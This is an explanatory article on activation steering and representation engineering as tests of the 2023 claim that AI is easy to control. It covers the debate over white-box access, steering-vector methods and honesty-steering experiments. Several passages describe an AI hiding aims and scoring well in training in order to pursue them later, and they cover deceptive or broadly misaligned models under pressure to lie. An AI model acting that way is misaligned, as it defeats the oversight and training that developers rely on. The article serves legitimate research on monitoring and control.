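# Activation steering and representation engineering as evidence for the white-box control claim

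## What did the 2023 argument claim about access to a model's internals?

Activation steering changes how an AI language model behaves by changing numbers inside the model while it runs. It is part of a wider research program called representation engineering, which looks for patterns of internal activity that go with high-level properties such as honesty, and uses them to monitor a model or push it toward or away from those properties. Most of this work dates from 2023 and after. Also in 2023, two machine-learning researchers, Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose, argued that AI would be easy to control, partly because developers can see and alter everything inside it. Steering looks like an obvious test of their argument, but how good a test it is depends on what they meant, and readers disagreed about that from the start.

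### Weights, activations and directions

A language model takes in text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and produces a probability for every token that could come next. It computes these probabilities through a long chain of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are its weights, and a large model has billions of them. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed in ordinary use and are the same for every user. The intermediate results of the computation are called activations. They depend on the text, so the model computes new ones for each token. Editing an activation therefore changes only one run, unlike editing a weight, which changes the model in every later conversation.

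Nearly all current language models are transformers, which stack many layers of computation. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which has thousands of entries in a large model. Each layer reads this list, *h*, along with information from the lists of earlier tokens, computes an update *u*, and passes *h* + *u* to the next layer. Because layers add to the list rather than replace it, much later layers can still use what an early layer wrote or what an experimenter added by hand.

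Training works by gradient descent. The developer picks a loss *L*, a number that is high when the model's outputs are bad by some chosen standard. An algorithm called backpropagation then starts from the output and moves back through the layers, and, as Quanta Magazine (2021) explains, calculates how much each neuron's weights contributed to the error. The result is a slope for every weight, and the full set of slopes is the gradient. Each weight *w* then takes a small step against its slope:

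*w*(new) = *w* − *η* · ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *η* is the step size. The computer repeats this over a vast number of examples, and nobody has to know what any particular weight does. Some neuroscientists, including Francis Crick, objected early on that real brains could not work this way. This difference between networks and brains matters for what follows.

The last term is "direction". A concept rarely has its own neuron in a model. *The Story So Far*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a small example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together might stand for "cat", neurons 1 and 3 for "chair", and neurons 2 and 3 for "bread". Ten thousand neurons contain about 50 million such pairs, so a network can hold far more concepts than it has neurons. If each of the three neurons is treated as an axis, "cat" is the direction (1, 1, 0) and "chair" is (1, 0, 1). Multiplying a set of activations by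 (1, 1, 0) entry by entry and adding the results measures how much "cat" the set contains. The cat pattern scores 2. Adding a positive multiple of (1, 1, 0) to the activations makes them more cat-like.

The chair and bread patterns, though, both score 1 on the same measure. When many concepts share few neurons, their directions overlap, so pushing along one changes the readings of others. Steering researchers use the same arithmetic in thousands of dimensions, with properties such as honesty or refusal instead of cats. They have to test whether a given property has a usable direction at all.

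### The argument of September and November 2023

The argument first appeared in September 2023, during a week of debate on the Effective Altruism Forum about whether governments should pause AI development. Pope had just won a $50,000 first prize from the funder Open Philanthropy. According to Oregon State University's *The conscience of AI*, Pope used the winning essay to attack the premises of the "sharp left turn", a scenario in which AI abruptly departs from human values as its abilities spread to new domains.

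In his contribution to the debate, Pope sorted methods of control into three kinds, for both humans and AIs. Prompting means influencing what another mind perceives, and with humans it includes offers, threats and arguments. Training means intervening on how another mind learns, as parents and schools do. A cognitive intervention means "directly modifying another's cognition to influence their current actions". People seldom do this to each other, and only by crude means; Pope's example was getting somebody drunk to make them more agreeable. He wrote that researchers already commonly used such techniques on AIs.

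Pope held that developers have a stronger version of each kind of control than anyone has over a human. They control everything a model reads and can try a thousand prompts without the model retaining any trace of the earlier ones. They choose the exact learning objective, whereas a parent can only guess what a child's brain is rewarding. White-box access (being able to see and change a model's weights and activations as well as its inputs and outputs) helps even with prompting, because developers can use the internals to search for the prompt that works best on a particular model.

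Pope added that research on controlling AIs should move faster than research on controlling people. An experimenter can restore a model to its exact earlier state after each trial, so one experiment does not affect the next. A method that works can be applied to every copy of the model. In his example, it would make economic sense to spend $50 million on perfectly controlling an AI, but not on perfectly controlling a single human. However, his larger worry was that controllable AI would concentrate power in the hands of whoever could pay for it.

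The argument takes its name from a comparison with brains in Belrose's (2023) *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*. Human and animal brains are black boxes, she wrote, because nobody can observe most of what goes on in them. Scanners such as fMRI detect blood flow, a coarse proxy for neurons firing. Implanted electrodes reach a tiny fraction of the brain's 86 billion neurons, and nobody has a map of its 100 trillion connections and their strengths. With such a map and the ability to edit the connections, an optimization algorithm could work out which ones to change to get a desired behavior. Without it, parents and teachers rely on role models, rewards and punishments, and sometimes a child rebels and does the opposite. Belrose called artificial neural networks white boxes because developers have "full read-write access to their internals", which in her account they use mainly for gradient descent.

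She also counted an animal's reward system as a crude natural form of white-box control, because it updates neural circuits directly by simple rules. This system reliably produces empathy and parental instinct. If such a simple mechanism can do that, she argued, developers with far finer tools should do at least as well.

In November 2023 Belrose and Pope combined the two lines in a joint essay, "AI is easy to control", on a new website called AI Optimists. They put the risk of human extinction from AI at about 1%. Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, quotes the essay at length. The essay repeats the comparison with brains almost word for word and adds the image of people "poking and prodding" at a brain's learning algorithms from outside. Belrose and Pope stressed that developers can test large numbers of cognitive interventions by placing the model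 in many simulated environments and comparing its behavior with and without each intervention, resetting its memory each time.

The essay claims that people will stay in control of AI, with each generation of AI helping to control the next. As a fallback, it claims that training can instill human values in future systems even if they work too fast for direct human supervision. Steering is much more relevant to the first claim, since it acts on a model from outside its training, whatever values the model has.

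### Can gradient descent miss a hidden aim?

Belrose's boldest claim, made in September, was that gradient descent is "almost impossible to trick" because its calculation covers everything the network computes. If a model were secretly planning murder, she argued, training would almost surely make the plan less likely, since plotting does nothing to earn good ratings from human reviewers. The November version added that training could take apart the circuitry behind the plot and reuse it to improve performance.

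A campaigner for a moratorium on AI disputed this in *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”*, arguing that a capable system with aims unrelated to human welfare will score well in training if it works out that it needs high scores to pursue those aims later. On this argument, gradient descent will improve the system's ability to score well, but the aims would not be pushed to change.

The arithmetic partly supports both sides. Backpropagation runs through every activation that feeds the output, but the slope it assigns to a weight measures only how that weight affects the loss on the training examples. If a piece of circuitry doesn't affect the loss on any of those examples, its weights have zero slope and stay as they are unless another part of training, such as a penalty on large weights, shrinks them. So full access to the internals does not by itself settle whether training removes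 a hidden aim. Belrose also needs her premise that gradient descent strongly favors the simplest solution that performs well, and that a secret plot is extra machinery. In the comments under her essay, she reframed the question as one about generalization. She argued that a model has internalized a goal if it keeps pursuing that goal in new situations, and she saw no sign that neural networks tend to generalize deceptively. This is an empirical prediction about training, and steering experiments can provide only indirect evidence about it.

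Byrnes, who studies the innate drives behind human behavior, also doubted the comparison with child-rearing. He thinks children turn out kind mostly because they evolved to want to fit in, and that crediting their parents' methods is a bit like crediting parents for a child's four-chambered heart. He suspects that the drives behind compassion would fit in a few hundred lines of pseudocode, but nobody has written them, and he did not see why a simple solution should reassure anyone while it remains unknown. Networks are still easier to measure and edit than brains, but his objection weakens the inference that because upbringing works with poor tools, training will work better with good ones.

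### What "white box" meant

The phrase "white box" caused more trouble than any other part of the argument. In many fields, a white box is a system whose workings people understand, and the complaint that neural networks are black boxes usually means that people don't understand them. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, still used "black box" in this sense in April 2025, when he recalled that conventional wisdom had for decades held models to be inscrutable.

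Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organization long pessimistic about AI risk, read the essay in this sense. In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Soares (2023) answered that there is "a huge gap between having the weights and understanding what's going on in there". He granted that having the weights was a reason for hope, but thought the slow pace of interpretability research undermined it. He also thought that studying a network's internals would probably show people how to make AI more capable before it showed them how to make it safe. He considered cognitive interventions useful tools with the same drawback, and thought any theory of machine cognition built on them would be a first theory, which tends to break when conditions change.

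In a reply beneath Soares's post, Pope said that Soares had misunderstood the white-box point. It had "~nothing to do with mech interp", meaning mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer networks into parts whose function a person can state. Pope's claim was that white-box optimization methods, which use a system's internals to adjust it, work better than methods that can only prod the system and observe how it responds. Pope said this holds even if whoever runs the optimizer has no idea how the system works.

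Belrose had already had much the same argument with Byrnes in September, after she wrote that developers can analyze and manipulate networks "at essentially no cost". Byrnes objected to "analyze". He said a trained model is like a program with a billion unlabeled parameters and no documentation, and that interpretability researchers spend months on small pieces of one. Belrose answered that the "no cost" claim holds for running a gradient-based optimizer, and that this is enough for "good-enough alignment". She added that an engineer given a terabyte of compiled software would have to decompile it and study it at length before adapting it, whereas a trillion network weights can be fine-tuned (trained further on new examples) for many purposes. Byrnes replied that a system can be easy to modify without being easy to understand, and vice versa. For example, a sealed box covered in knobs is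 adjustable but still a black box, and anyone can understand an old thermostat in half a minute even if a broken dial makes it impossible to adjust.

Byrnes seems to be right about the wording. Belrose did define "white box" as read-write access, but "analyze" implies more than a gradient provides. She also said openly that she was trying to replace the "black box" framing, which she found confusing too. Pope's claim is coherent and does not depend on the label. Engineers adjusted networks by gradient descent for decades while understanding very little of how they worked inside.

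Soares has continued to argue that AI is poorly understood. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an If Anyone Builds It page accompanying his later book with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the two put progress in interpretability at less than a thousandth of what engineers normally know about their own programs, though they admit that they did not calculate the figure. They also reverse the comparison with biology, arguing that biologists know far more about bodies than interpretability researchers know about AI, even though biologists cannot read out the position of every atom in a body. Good understanding is therefore possible without good access, and good access does not guarantee it.

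Byrnes proposed that everyone drop both phrases and accept two statements instead. The first is that if a language model reliably outputs "apple" after some prompt, it might take decades of work to explain to a human's satisfaction why it did not output "banana". By contrast, if an airplane tends to pitch left in thin air, its designers can probably find out why fairly soon. The second is that anyone who trains a language model can view all its weights and activations and run gradient descent on the weights, which nobody can do to a mouse brain, let alone a human one. Byrnes added that neither statement alone should make a person optimistic or pessimistic about the risk from AI.

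### Where steering fits

Steering falls between Byrnes's two statements. It relies on the access described in the second, since the researcher reads activations and adds to them. It also requires a little of the understanding described as missing in the first, because someone has to find which direction corresponds to honesty before steering along it. It does not require a full account of why the model chose "apple". Belrose had allowed for something like steering. She called interpretability the "icing on the cake", a way to steer models better than developers already could. She was pessimistic about tracing circuits in detail, but expected the really useful methods to need fewer resources.

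Steering is a cognitive intervention by Pope's definition, because it changes a model's processing now in order to change what the model does now. It therefore directly tests the claim about such interventions. It also tests the opposing claim in *Some quick thoughts on “AI is easy to control”* that read and write access to weights and activations "doesn't allow us to control what AI thinks about". If researchers can add a direction to a model's activations and reliably make it more honest, that opposing claim is too strong, at least for the models they tried.

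Steering tests the claim about white-box optimization only indirectly, because it leaves the weights unchanged. Even if steering failed completely, gradient descent might still shape models well. Pope could say so without changing his position, since he had tied the white-box point to optimization in December 2023, before most of the steering results came in. If steering succeeds, then training has left properties like honesty in a form that simple arithmetic can act on. That is mildly good news for anyone who hopes to train them in, but it doesn't show that training has set them to the levels developers want. Comparisons between steering and fine-tuning test the claim more directly, because fine-tuning is itself gradient descent.

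Another limit concerns which AI systems the argument covers. Byrnes asked Belrose and Pope to disavow their essay in advance for any future AI trained in a substantially different way from language models, and he had in mind systems that keep learning as they act, as brains do. Reading the morning newspaper would change such a system's weights, so experiments run on it the day before might no longer hold. Belrose refused. She replied that the argument holds wherever developers align AI by white-box optimization, and that they can include the ongoing learning in their tests. Experiments on language models with fixed weights cannot settle this disagreement.

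What such experiments can do is answer five narrower questions, each of which picks up something that Pope and Belrose claimed or needed.

1. Can developers read behavior from inside the model? This is the "read" half of read-write access. A reading is worth most when it reveals something the output does not, for instance that a model is asserting what it internally represents as false.

2. Can they change behavior from inside? A direction that merely accompanies honesty is no use for control. Adding it has to make the model more honest, without wrecking the rest of what the model does.

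3. Does this beat methods that work from outside? Anyone with a chat window can write a prompt. Where a well-written prompt does the job as well as an edit to the activations, access to the internals has added little.

4. Does the effect last through long tasks? Pope defined cognitive interventions by their influence on *current* actions, and the experiments he had in mind reset the model each time. An AI agent may take hundreds of steps in a row, each building on the last, and any damage from the intervention can build up along with them.

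5. Does it hold as models become more capable? Belrose and Pope were making a forecast, and the systems they wanted to reassure people about did not exist in 2023. Success on a small model supports the forecast only if the same methods keep working on larger ones.

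## How is a steering vector made and applied?

A steering vector is usually the difference between a model's average activations on texts that show some property and its average activations on similar texts that lack it. Researchers can use this vector to detect the property in new activations or to push the model toward it.

### From contrasting prompts to a vector

Contrastive activation addition, a widely used recipe, uses multiple-choice questions as the texts. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) uses questions with two answers, one showing a behavior and the other its opposite. For example, one question asks the model whether it consents to a change that would make it use more slang, with (A) for yes and (B) for no. Each question becomes two prompts that differ only in the answer letter at the end.

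The model processes every prompt, and the researcher saves the residual stream at one chosen layer, at the position of that last letter. Call the average over the prompts that show the behavior *μ*₊ and the average over the others *μ*₋. The steering vector is

*v* = *μ*₊ − *μ*₋

The topic and wording of each question appear on both sides and cancel. The answer letters cancel only if the behavior is option A in some questions and option B in others; otherwise *v* would partly represent "answer A". The method needs no gradients, and Panickssery and colleagues could make a vector in under five minutes on a single GPU.

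Dividing *v* by its length gives the unit vector *u* = *v*/‖*v*‖, which keeps the direction and drops the size. Researchers can then do three things with a new activation *h*:

- Reading: *s* = *u* · *h*. This is the multiply-and-add measure from the cat example, and its result is called the projection of *h* on *u*.
- Addition: *h*′ = *h* + *αv*. The multiplier *α* sets the steering strength, and a negative *α* pushes away from the property.
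- Removal: *h*′ = *h* − (*u* · *h*)*u*. This subtracts exactly as much of the direction as *h* contains.

Suppose the residual stream had only three numbers per token, and the averages were *μ*₊ = (4, 5, 1) and *μ*₋ = (1, 1, 1). Then *v* = (3, 4, 0), its length is √(9 + 16) = 5, and *u* = (0.6, 0.8, 0). The third number has the same average in both sets of prompts, so it does not affect the reading, and steering does not change it.

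A new text produces the activation *h* = (2, 1, 3), whose projection is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.0. Researchers can compare this with the midpoint between the projections of the two averages, as *DISCO* (2025) does. The averages project to 6.4 and 1.4, so the midpoint is 3.9, and the new text counts as lacking the property because its projection is lower. Adding 0.8*v*, which is (2.4, 3.2, 0), to *h* gives (4.4, 4.2, 3) and raises the projection to 6.0, close to that of the positive average. Removing the direction from *h* instead gives (0.8, −0.6, 3), whose projection is 0.

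Removing the direction overshoots in this example, because it sets the activation's component along it to 0, while texts without the property average 1.4.

### Three papers from 2023

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues made steering vectors by subtraction. They ran a language model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and took the difference in activations at one layer. They then scaled this difference and added it to the model's activations while the model processed a user's prompt. Earlier researchers had mostly searched for each vector by gradient descent. GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019, normally continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but with the love vector added it wrote "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever". A vector for weddings raised the share of completions containing wedding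 words from about 2% to over 90% at the best layer.

Turner and colleagues also hypothesized that editing activations might produce outputs that no prompt can. A model trained on eloquent poets and awkward mathematicians may have the machinery to write eloquent mathematics. But if nothing in its training text combined the two, it will assign such prose a low probability, and there may be no prompt that produces it. Activating both sets of machinery directly might produce it. This hypothesis bears on whether access to a model's internals allows any control that prompting doesn't.

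*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) gave the wider program its name. It takes from neuroscience the view that high-level cognition is best studied in the activity of populations of neurons rather than in single neurons and their wiring. Its reading procedure puts each text into a prompt asking the model how much of a concept, such as honesty, the text contains. It records the activation at the last token, just before the model answers, and subtracts the activations of one text from those of another. Principal component analysis then finds the direction along which these differences vary most, called the "reading vector". Between 5 and 128 texts are typically enough. The texts need no labels, though a few labeled ones help to determine which way along the vector means more of the concept. To capture a behavior, such as lying, the procedure instead instructs the model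 to do it or not to do it, and records the activations at every token of the response.

To control the model, Zou and colleagues used addition and removal as above, plus an operation that pushes an activation further toward whichever side it already leans. They also tried computing a new vector for every input by running the input under two opposing prompts and taking the difference in activations. This "contrast vector" steered considerably better than a fixed one but requires extra runs of the model for each input.

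At the end of the year, Panickssery and colleagues introduced contrastive activation addition, which kept the subtraction but averaged over hundreds of pairs because a vector made from a single pair contains a lot of noise. Llama 2 generated text calling a dessert-only diet a great idea when they added a vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and a warning about sugar and fat when they subtracted it.

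### Layer, position and strength

Researchers usually choose a layer by trying many. Panickssery and colleagues swept all the layers of Llama 2 and found the largest effects at layer 13 of 32 in the 7-billion-parameter version and at layer 14 or 15 of 40 in the 13-billion-parameter version. Middle layers often work best, and *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) gives the usual explanation, which is that early layers process low-level features of the text, while late layers are already close to the final output. One exception is the wedding vector, which worked best at layer 6 of 48 in GPT-2-XL.

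Researchers also differ on where in the text they add the vector. Panickssery and colleagues added it at every token after the user's prompt. *Steering Awareness* (2025) added it only at the last token of the prompt. In *Aggregate and conquer*, Beaglehole, Boix-Adserà and colleagues (2025) added vectors at every token and every layer.

Strength is the hardest setting to compare across papers. Vectors made from different prompts have different lengths, so the same *α* can mean a gentle push in one experiment and a violent one in another. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, avoid this by scaling the push to the activation:

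*h*′ = *h* + *a*‖*h*‖*w*

Here *w* is a unit vector, so *a* = 0.1 means a push one-tenth as long as the activation itself. Their standard comparison uses *a* = 0.1 in a Llama and a Qwen model, and *a* = 0.01 in a Gemma model, whose activations are far larger. In the worked example, the added vector had length 4 and the activation about 3.7, so *a* was above 1, which is extreme by this measure. The usable limit is much lower in real models, and Panickssery and colleagues capped their multipliers because larger ones made the text worse.

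### The linear representation hypothesis

Steering with one fixed vector assumes that a property lies along roughly the same direction whatever the text is about. The general form of this assumption is the linear representation hypothesis, that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. The idea goes back to word embeddings, which are lists of numbers that stand for words. In 2013 researchers reported that "king" minus "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", as if the same gender direction separated both pairs. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers using the hypothesis's name in 2023 and 447 in 2025.

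The strong version of the claim that networks represent features as directions covers every feature, while the weak version covers only some. The strong version is false. GPT-2-small and Mistral 7B, for instance, place the days of the week around a circle. A straight push from one day toward the opposite side passes through the middle of the circle, where there is no day. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that the output changes smoothly from one day to another when the push follows the curve instead.

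The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, and evidence for one feature in one model does not carry over to another feature or a newer model. Lee and colleagues therefore want every such claim tied to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset. Such a narrow claim is enough for steering, which needs only the one direction it uses, but researchers have to look for a direction again for each new feature or model. The result can also depend on how they define the feature. In a small model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes identified whether a square held a black or a white piece with only 62–75% accuracy, but accuracy reached 99% when researchers asked whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent.

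*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) proves, for a simplified mathematical model, that straight directions arise as a by-product of learning next-token probabilities. This suggests that directions do not depend on one particular architecture. However, Lee and colleagues point out that such proofs cover only the last layer, whereas researchers mostly steer in the middle layers.

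### How one vector changes a whole answer

The last layer is also where the effect of steering is easiest to calculate. A model scores each possible next token by multiplying the final activation *h* with a list of numbers *g* for that token, then turns the scores into probabilities. For two tokens A and B, this gives

log(*P*(A)/*P*(B)) = *h* · (*g*(A) − *g*(B))

Adding *αv* to *h* therefore shifts the log-odds by the same amount, *αv* · (*g*(A) − *g*(B)), for every prompt. If *v* comes from loving and hateful text, a single addition can make many affectionate words more likely and many hostile ones less likely.

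When a researcher adds the vector in a middle layer, later layers transform it before it reaches the output, so the formula no longer holds exactly. But *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) describes a similar pattern in whole behaviors. Within a moderate range of strengths, steering shifts the model's log-odds for a concept in proportion to the multiplier, as though it had changed the model's prior belief. The probability of the behavior therefore follows an S-shaped curve. Adding 2 to the log-odds raises the probability from 5% to 28%, or from 50% to 88%. When the probability is already near 0% or 100%, the same shift may barely change it.

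The effect also builds up as the answer grows, because each token the model produces becomes part of its input. If steering changes the opening of a reply, the model continues from that new opening. For example, *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained vectors to improve mathematical reasoning and added them at the last layer. The largest change was to the first token of the answer. Putting that token after the prompt, with no steering, reproduced a substantial part of the gain in accuracy, so some successful steering may amount to choosing a good first token.

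### Conditions, targets and learned vectors

Plain addition applies the same push to every input. A vector that makes a model refuse dangerous requests will also make it refuse to name two countries that use the euro. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, dealt with this by adding a second vector that serves as a switch. This condition vector *c* comes from contrasting prompts about, say, harmful and harmless subjects. While the model reads a request, the program measures how closely the activation lines up with *c*. If the similarity passes a threshold *θ*, the program adds the behavior vector from then on, and otherwise it leaves the model alone:

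*h*′ = *h* + *f* · *αv*, where *f* is 1 if the similarity exceeds *θ* and 0 if not

Developers can combine several conditions, or reverse one to get a rule such as "refuse unless the question concerns legal advice". Steering then works only as well as the reading that triggers it. *Right Token, Right Time* (2026) describes a controller that decides at every token whether to steer. Steering at one token changes the activations used for the next decision, which creates a feedback loop that can oscillate or drift. The paper uses control engineering to derive a stability test, which depends on how strongly one token's state carries over to the next, how far a steered token shifts that state, and how the controller is tuned.

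Another problem with plain addition, which *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) stresses, is that it ignores how much of a behavior is already there. In the worked example, adding 0.8*v* took an activation from 2.0 to 6.0, but it would take one already at 6.0 to 10.0. Researchers can instead choose a target *T* for the projection:

*h*′ = *h* + (*T* − *u* · *h*)*u*

With *T* = 6.4, the positive average, the first activation moves by 4.4 and the second by 0.4. Removal is the case where *T* = 0. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on Llama-3.1-8B, which usually obeys the user when the user and developer give conflicting instructions. Steering toward the developer's side raised compliance from 0.132 to 0.530 with addition and to 0.522 with a matched target. The matched target's main advantage was more coherent text at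 extreme strengths.

Researchers have also returned to gradient descent to find vectors. Bidirectional preference optimization keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts only the vector, until adding it makes one kind of response more probable and subtracting it makes the opposite kind more probable. Beaglehole and colleagues instead trained nonlinear predictors of a concept on each layer's activations, from as few as 64 labeled prompts, and steered along the direction to which each predictor was most sensitive. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) says that learned vectors can give strong control, but are more complicated to train, are harder to interpret and have more settings to tune. A vector trained by gradient descent also fits two of Pope's categories, because applying it is a cognitive intervention and producing it is white-box optimization. Its success requires no more understanding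 of the model than fine-tuning does.

### Why a good reading direction may steer badly

Zou and colleagues warned from the start that a direction that can be used to detect a property well may fail to control it, because detection requires only that the direction correlate with the property.

There is also a geometric reason, which the worked example can show. Keep *v* = (3, 4, 0), and suppose that activations within each group scatter around their average. Let the first number vary independently with variance 1. Let the second have variance 2, half of it from noise that it shares with the third number, and let the third consist of that shared noise alone. A probe can now do better than *v* by subtracting the third number to cancel the noise in the second. The standard formula for the best linear probe, the Fisher discriminant, is

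*w* = Σ⁻¹(*μ*₊ − *μ*₋)

where Σ is the matrix of variances and covariances within the groups. Here *w* = (3, 4, −4). Along *w* the two groups lie 5 standard deviations apart, compared with 3.9 along *v*. But adding *w* to an activation would shift the third number as much as the second, although the third has nothing to do with the property. What helps a probe ignore noise becomes an unwanted side effect in steering.

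Sadeghi and Becker tested this on truthfulness and sentiment in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. They built a range of directions between a version of *w* and the mean difference, and compared them at strengths that disturbed the models' predictions on neutral text by the same amount. The best probes ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 96–98% of the time, compared with 60–89% for the mean difference. But when used to steer truthfulness, the best probe had only 21–64% of the mean difference's effect. For sentiment, the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference, though Sadeghi and Becker attributed this largely to using different kinds of text for probing and steering. Across a sweep of layers, the best steering direction was either the best probe or closer to the mean difference in 59 of 60 cases.

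Balp-Straffon and colleagues found the same split in their tests of conflicts between developer and user. The direction that best separated the outcomes, computed with the same formula as *w*, raised compliance only from 0.132 to 0.156. The direction that reached 0.530 was an average of four trained probes, one for each type of conflict, so probes can be useful for steering. None of the four came close to the average when used alone.

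Park, Nief and colleagues (2026), in *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, regard adding a probe to an activation as a category mistake. A probe turns an activation into a score, as a list of prices turns the quantities in a shopping basket into a total, so adding the two is like adding prices to quantities. Their alternative, dual steering, converts the final activation into the probability-weighted average of the output tokens' vectors, adds the probe to that average, and converts the result back. They prove that, under certain assumptions, this reaches a given probe score with the least change to everything else the model might output. In Gemma-3-4B, dual steering with a probe for third-person verbs moved probability from "maintain" to "maintains", whereas adding the probe directly to the activation moved much of it to the unrelated word "to". The method applies only at the last layer,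 so it does not yet help with most steering.

Choosing a better direction may not help. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) describes a probe that predicts whether an answer will be correct before the model gives it. None of seven methods for steering with this signal, including the probe's own direction, the mean difference and three trained adapters, consistently raised the success rate on new questions. One adapter increased its reward during training but did no better on 12 new tasks than a random push of the same size. Activations can contain a signal that predicts an error without causing it, and changing such a signal does not correct the answer.

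## Can honesty and sycophancy be read and changed from inside?

Zou and colleagues call a model truthful if it avoids false statements, and honest if it asserts what it believes. A model that says something false out of ignorance is therefore untruthful but can still be honest. "Belief" and "lie" are loaded words for a language model, but many of these experiments define them in measurable terms. A model's belief is the answer it gives when nothing in the prompt pushes it toward another, and a lie is a statement that contradicts that answer.

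### The 2023 honesty experiments

Zou and colleagues tested honesty on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions. They first took each Llama 2 chat model's answer to be the option it assigned the highest probability. Accuracy was poor and did not improve with size (31.0% at 7 billion parameters, 35.9% at 13 billion and 29.9% at 70 billion). They then chose the option that scored highest on a truthfulness direction in the model's activations. With the best of three sets of example texts, accuracy rose to 58.9%, 54.2% and 69.8%. They concluded that the models often represent the right answer internally while giving a wrong one.

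Some of this knowledge was also available without reading the models' activations. When Zou and colleagues asked the models to describe in words how truthful each answer was, the largest model reached 59.2%. The smallest reached only 32.2%, so reading its activations helped it far more.

Steering produced smaller gains than reading did. A fixed honesty vector raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score from 31.0% to 34.1% and the 13-billion-parameter model's from 35.9% to 42.4%. Contrast vectors, which are recomputed for every input, raised the scores to 47.9% and 54.0% but required more than three times the computation. Prompting the models to be more truthful did not help.

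*Inference-Time Intervention* (2023) described a more selective method a few months earlier and tested it on the open models LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna. The method uses questions paired with answers labeled true or false to help locate the attention heads (the parts of a layer that bring in information from earlier tokens) whose activations are related to telling the truth. It then shifts those activations toward the "true" side while the model generates text. Because the labels come from outside the model, a direction found this way could reflect what people accept as true rather than what the model itself represents as true.

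### Steering honesty under pressure

Newer studies often use MASK, a benchmark that measures honesty separately from knowledge. It records a model's belief about a fact with a neutral question, then uses a prompt that gives the model an incentive to say something false, and checks whether the model's statement contradicts its recorded belief.

Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, used MASK to ask how steering should be spread over a model's layers. They found one honesty direction per layer from pairs of prompts telling the model to act honestly or dishonestly. They then steered at every layer *ℓ*, with a strength that follows a bell curve around the middle layer *μ*:

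*α*(*ℓ*) = exp(−(*ℓ* − *μ*)² / 2*σ*²)

The width *σ* determines how many layers get a substantial push. The table gives honesty scores on MASK, where higher is better.

| Model | No steering | One layer | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 14.0 | 29.3 | 31.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.1 | 31.4 | 34.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.8 | 33.3 | 38.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 18.9 | 40.7 | 32.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 28.2 | 28.2 | 34.7 |
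| Qwen 2.5 7B | 27.0 | 24.4 | 33.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 23.4 | 20.9 | 30.1 |

Spreading the steering across layers in a bell curve raised honesty in all seven models and beat single-layer steering in six. Steering at one layer made two of the Qwen models less honest. Placement mattered as well as total strength. Concentrating the same total strength in a band around the best layer cut Llama 3.1 8B's score to 11.9, well below its score without steering. Góral and colleagues chose their settings on a quarter of MASK and reported scores for the whole benchmark, so the gains may be slightly overstated.

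*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) uses a much larger model, Llama-3.3-70B. Its honesty direction comes from 50 scenarios in which the model plays an assistant that has made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. The honest and dishonest versions of each prompt differ only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect, and leaving out the mistake counts as dishonest.

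They compared plain addition (fixed steering) with two methods that act only when a token's reading *u* · *h* falls below a threshold *m*. The threshold is the point at which a classifier switches from "dishonest" to "honest". Target steering moves a low reading to a chosen value on the honest side. Mirror steering reflects it across the threshold:

*h*′ = *h* + 2*α*(*m* − *u* · *h*)*u*

With *α* = 1, a token two units below the threshold ends up two units above it, and a token just below the threshold barely moves.

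On 112 new scenarios with the dishonest instruction, all three methods raised the honesty score, assigned by another model, from about 23 out of 100 to between 62 and 77. With the honest instruction and no steering, the score was about 93. The methods differed much more in their side effects. When a judge compared steered and unsteered answers to ordinary requests, the mirror-steered model won about 42% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss. The models with fixed and target steering each won about 9% of the time.

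Target steering did poorly because it made large corrections to text that had nothing dishonest in it. This happened in Llama because activations on ordinary prompts fall near or below the honesty threshold. A threshold that separates honest from dishonest accounts of a mistake therefore doesn't identify dishonesty in every context.

Still, the vector worked far beyond the scenarios it came from. On MASK, honesty rose from 53.6% to 81.2% with target steering and 75.5% with mirror steering. Herbster and colleagues also tried it on a copy of the model that had become broadly misaligned after fine-tuning on risky financial advice. That copy's MASK score had dropped to 46.2%, and the vector from the original model raised it to 79.4% with target steering and 74.6% with mirror steering.

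In the game Among Us, impostors win by deceiving their crewmates. Steering only the impostors raised the crewmates' win rate from 49% to 95% with target steering and to 80% with mirror steering. The 80% is probably the better measure of honesty, because target steering also made Llama less capable, and a less capable impostor would lose more often even if it were no more honest.

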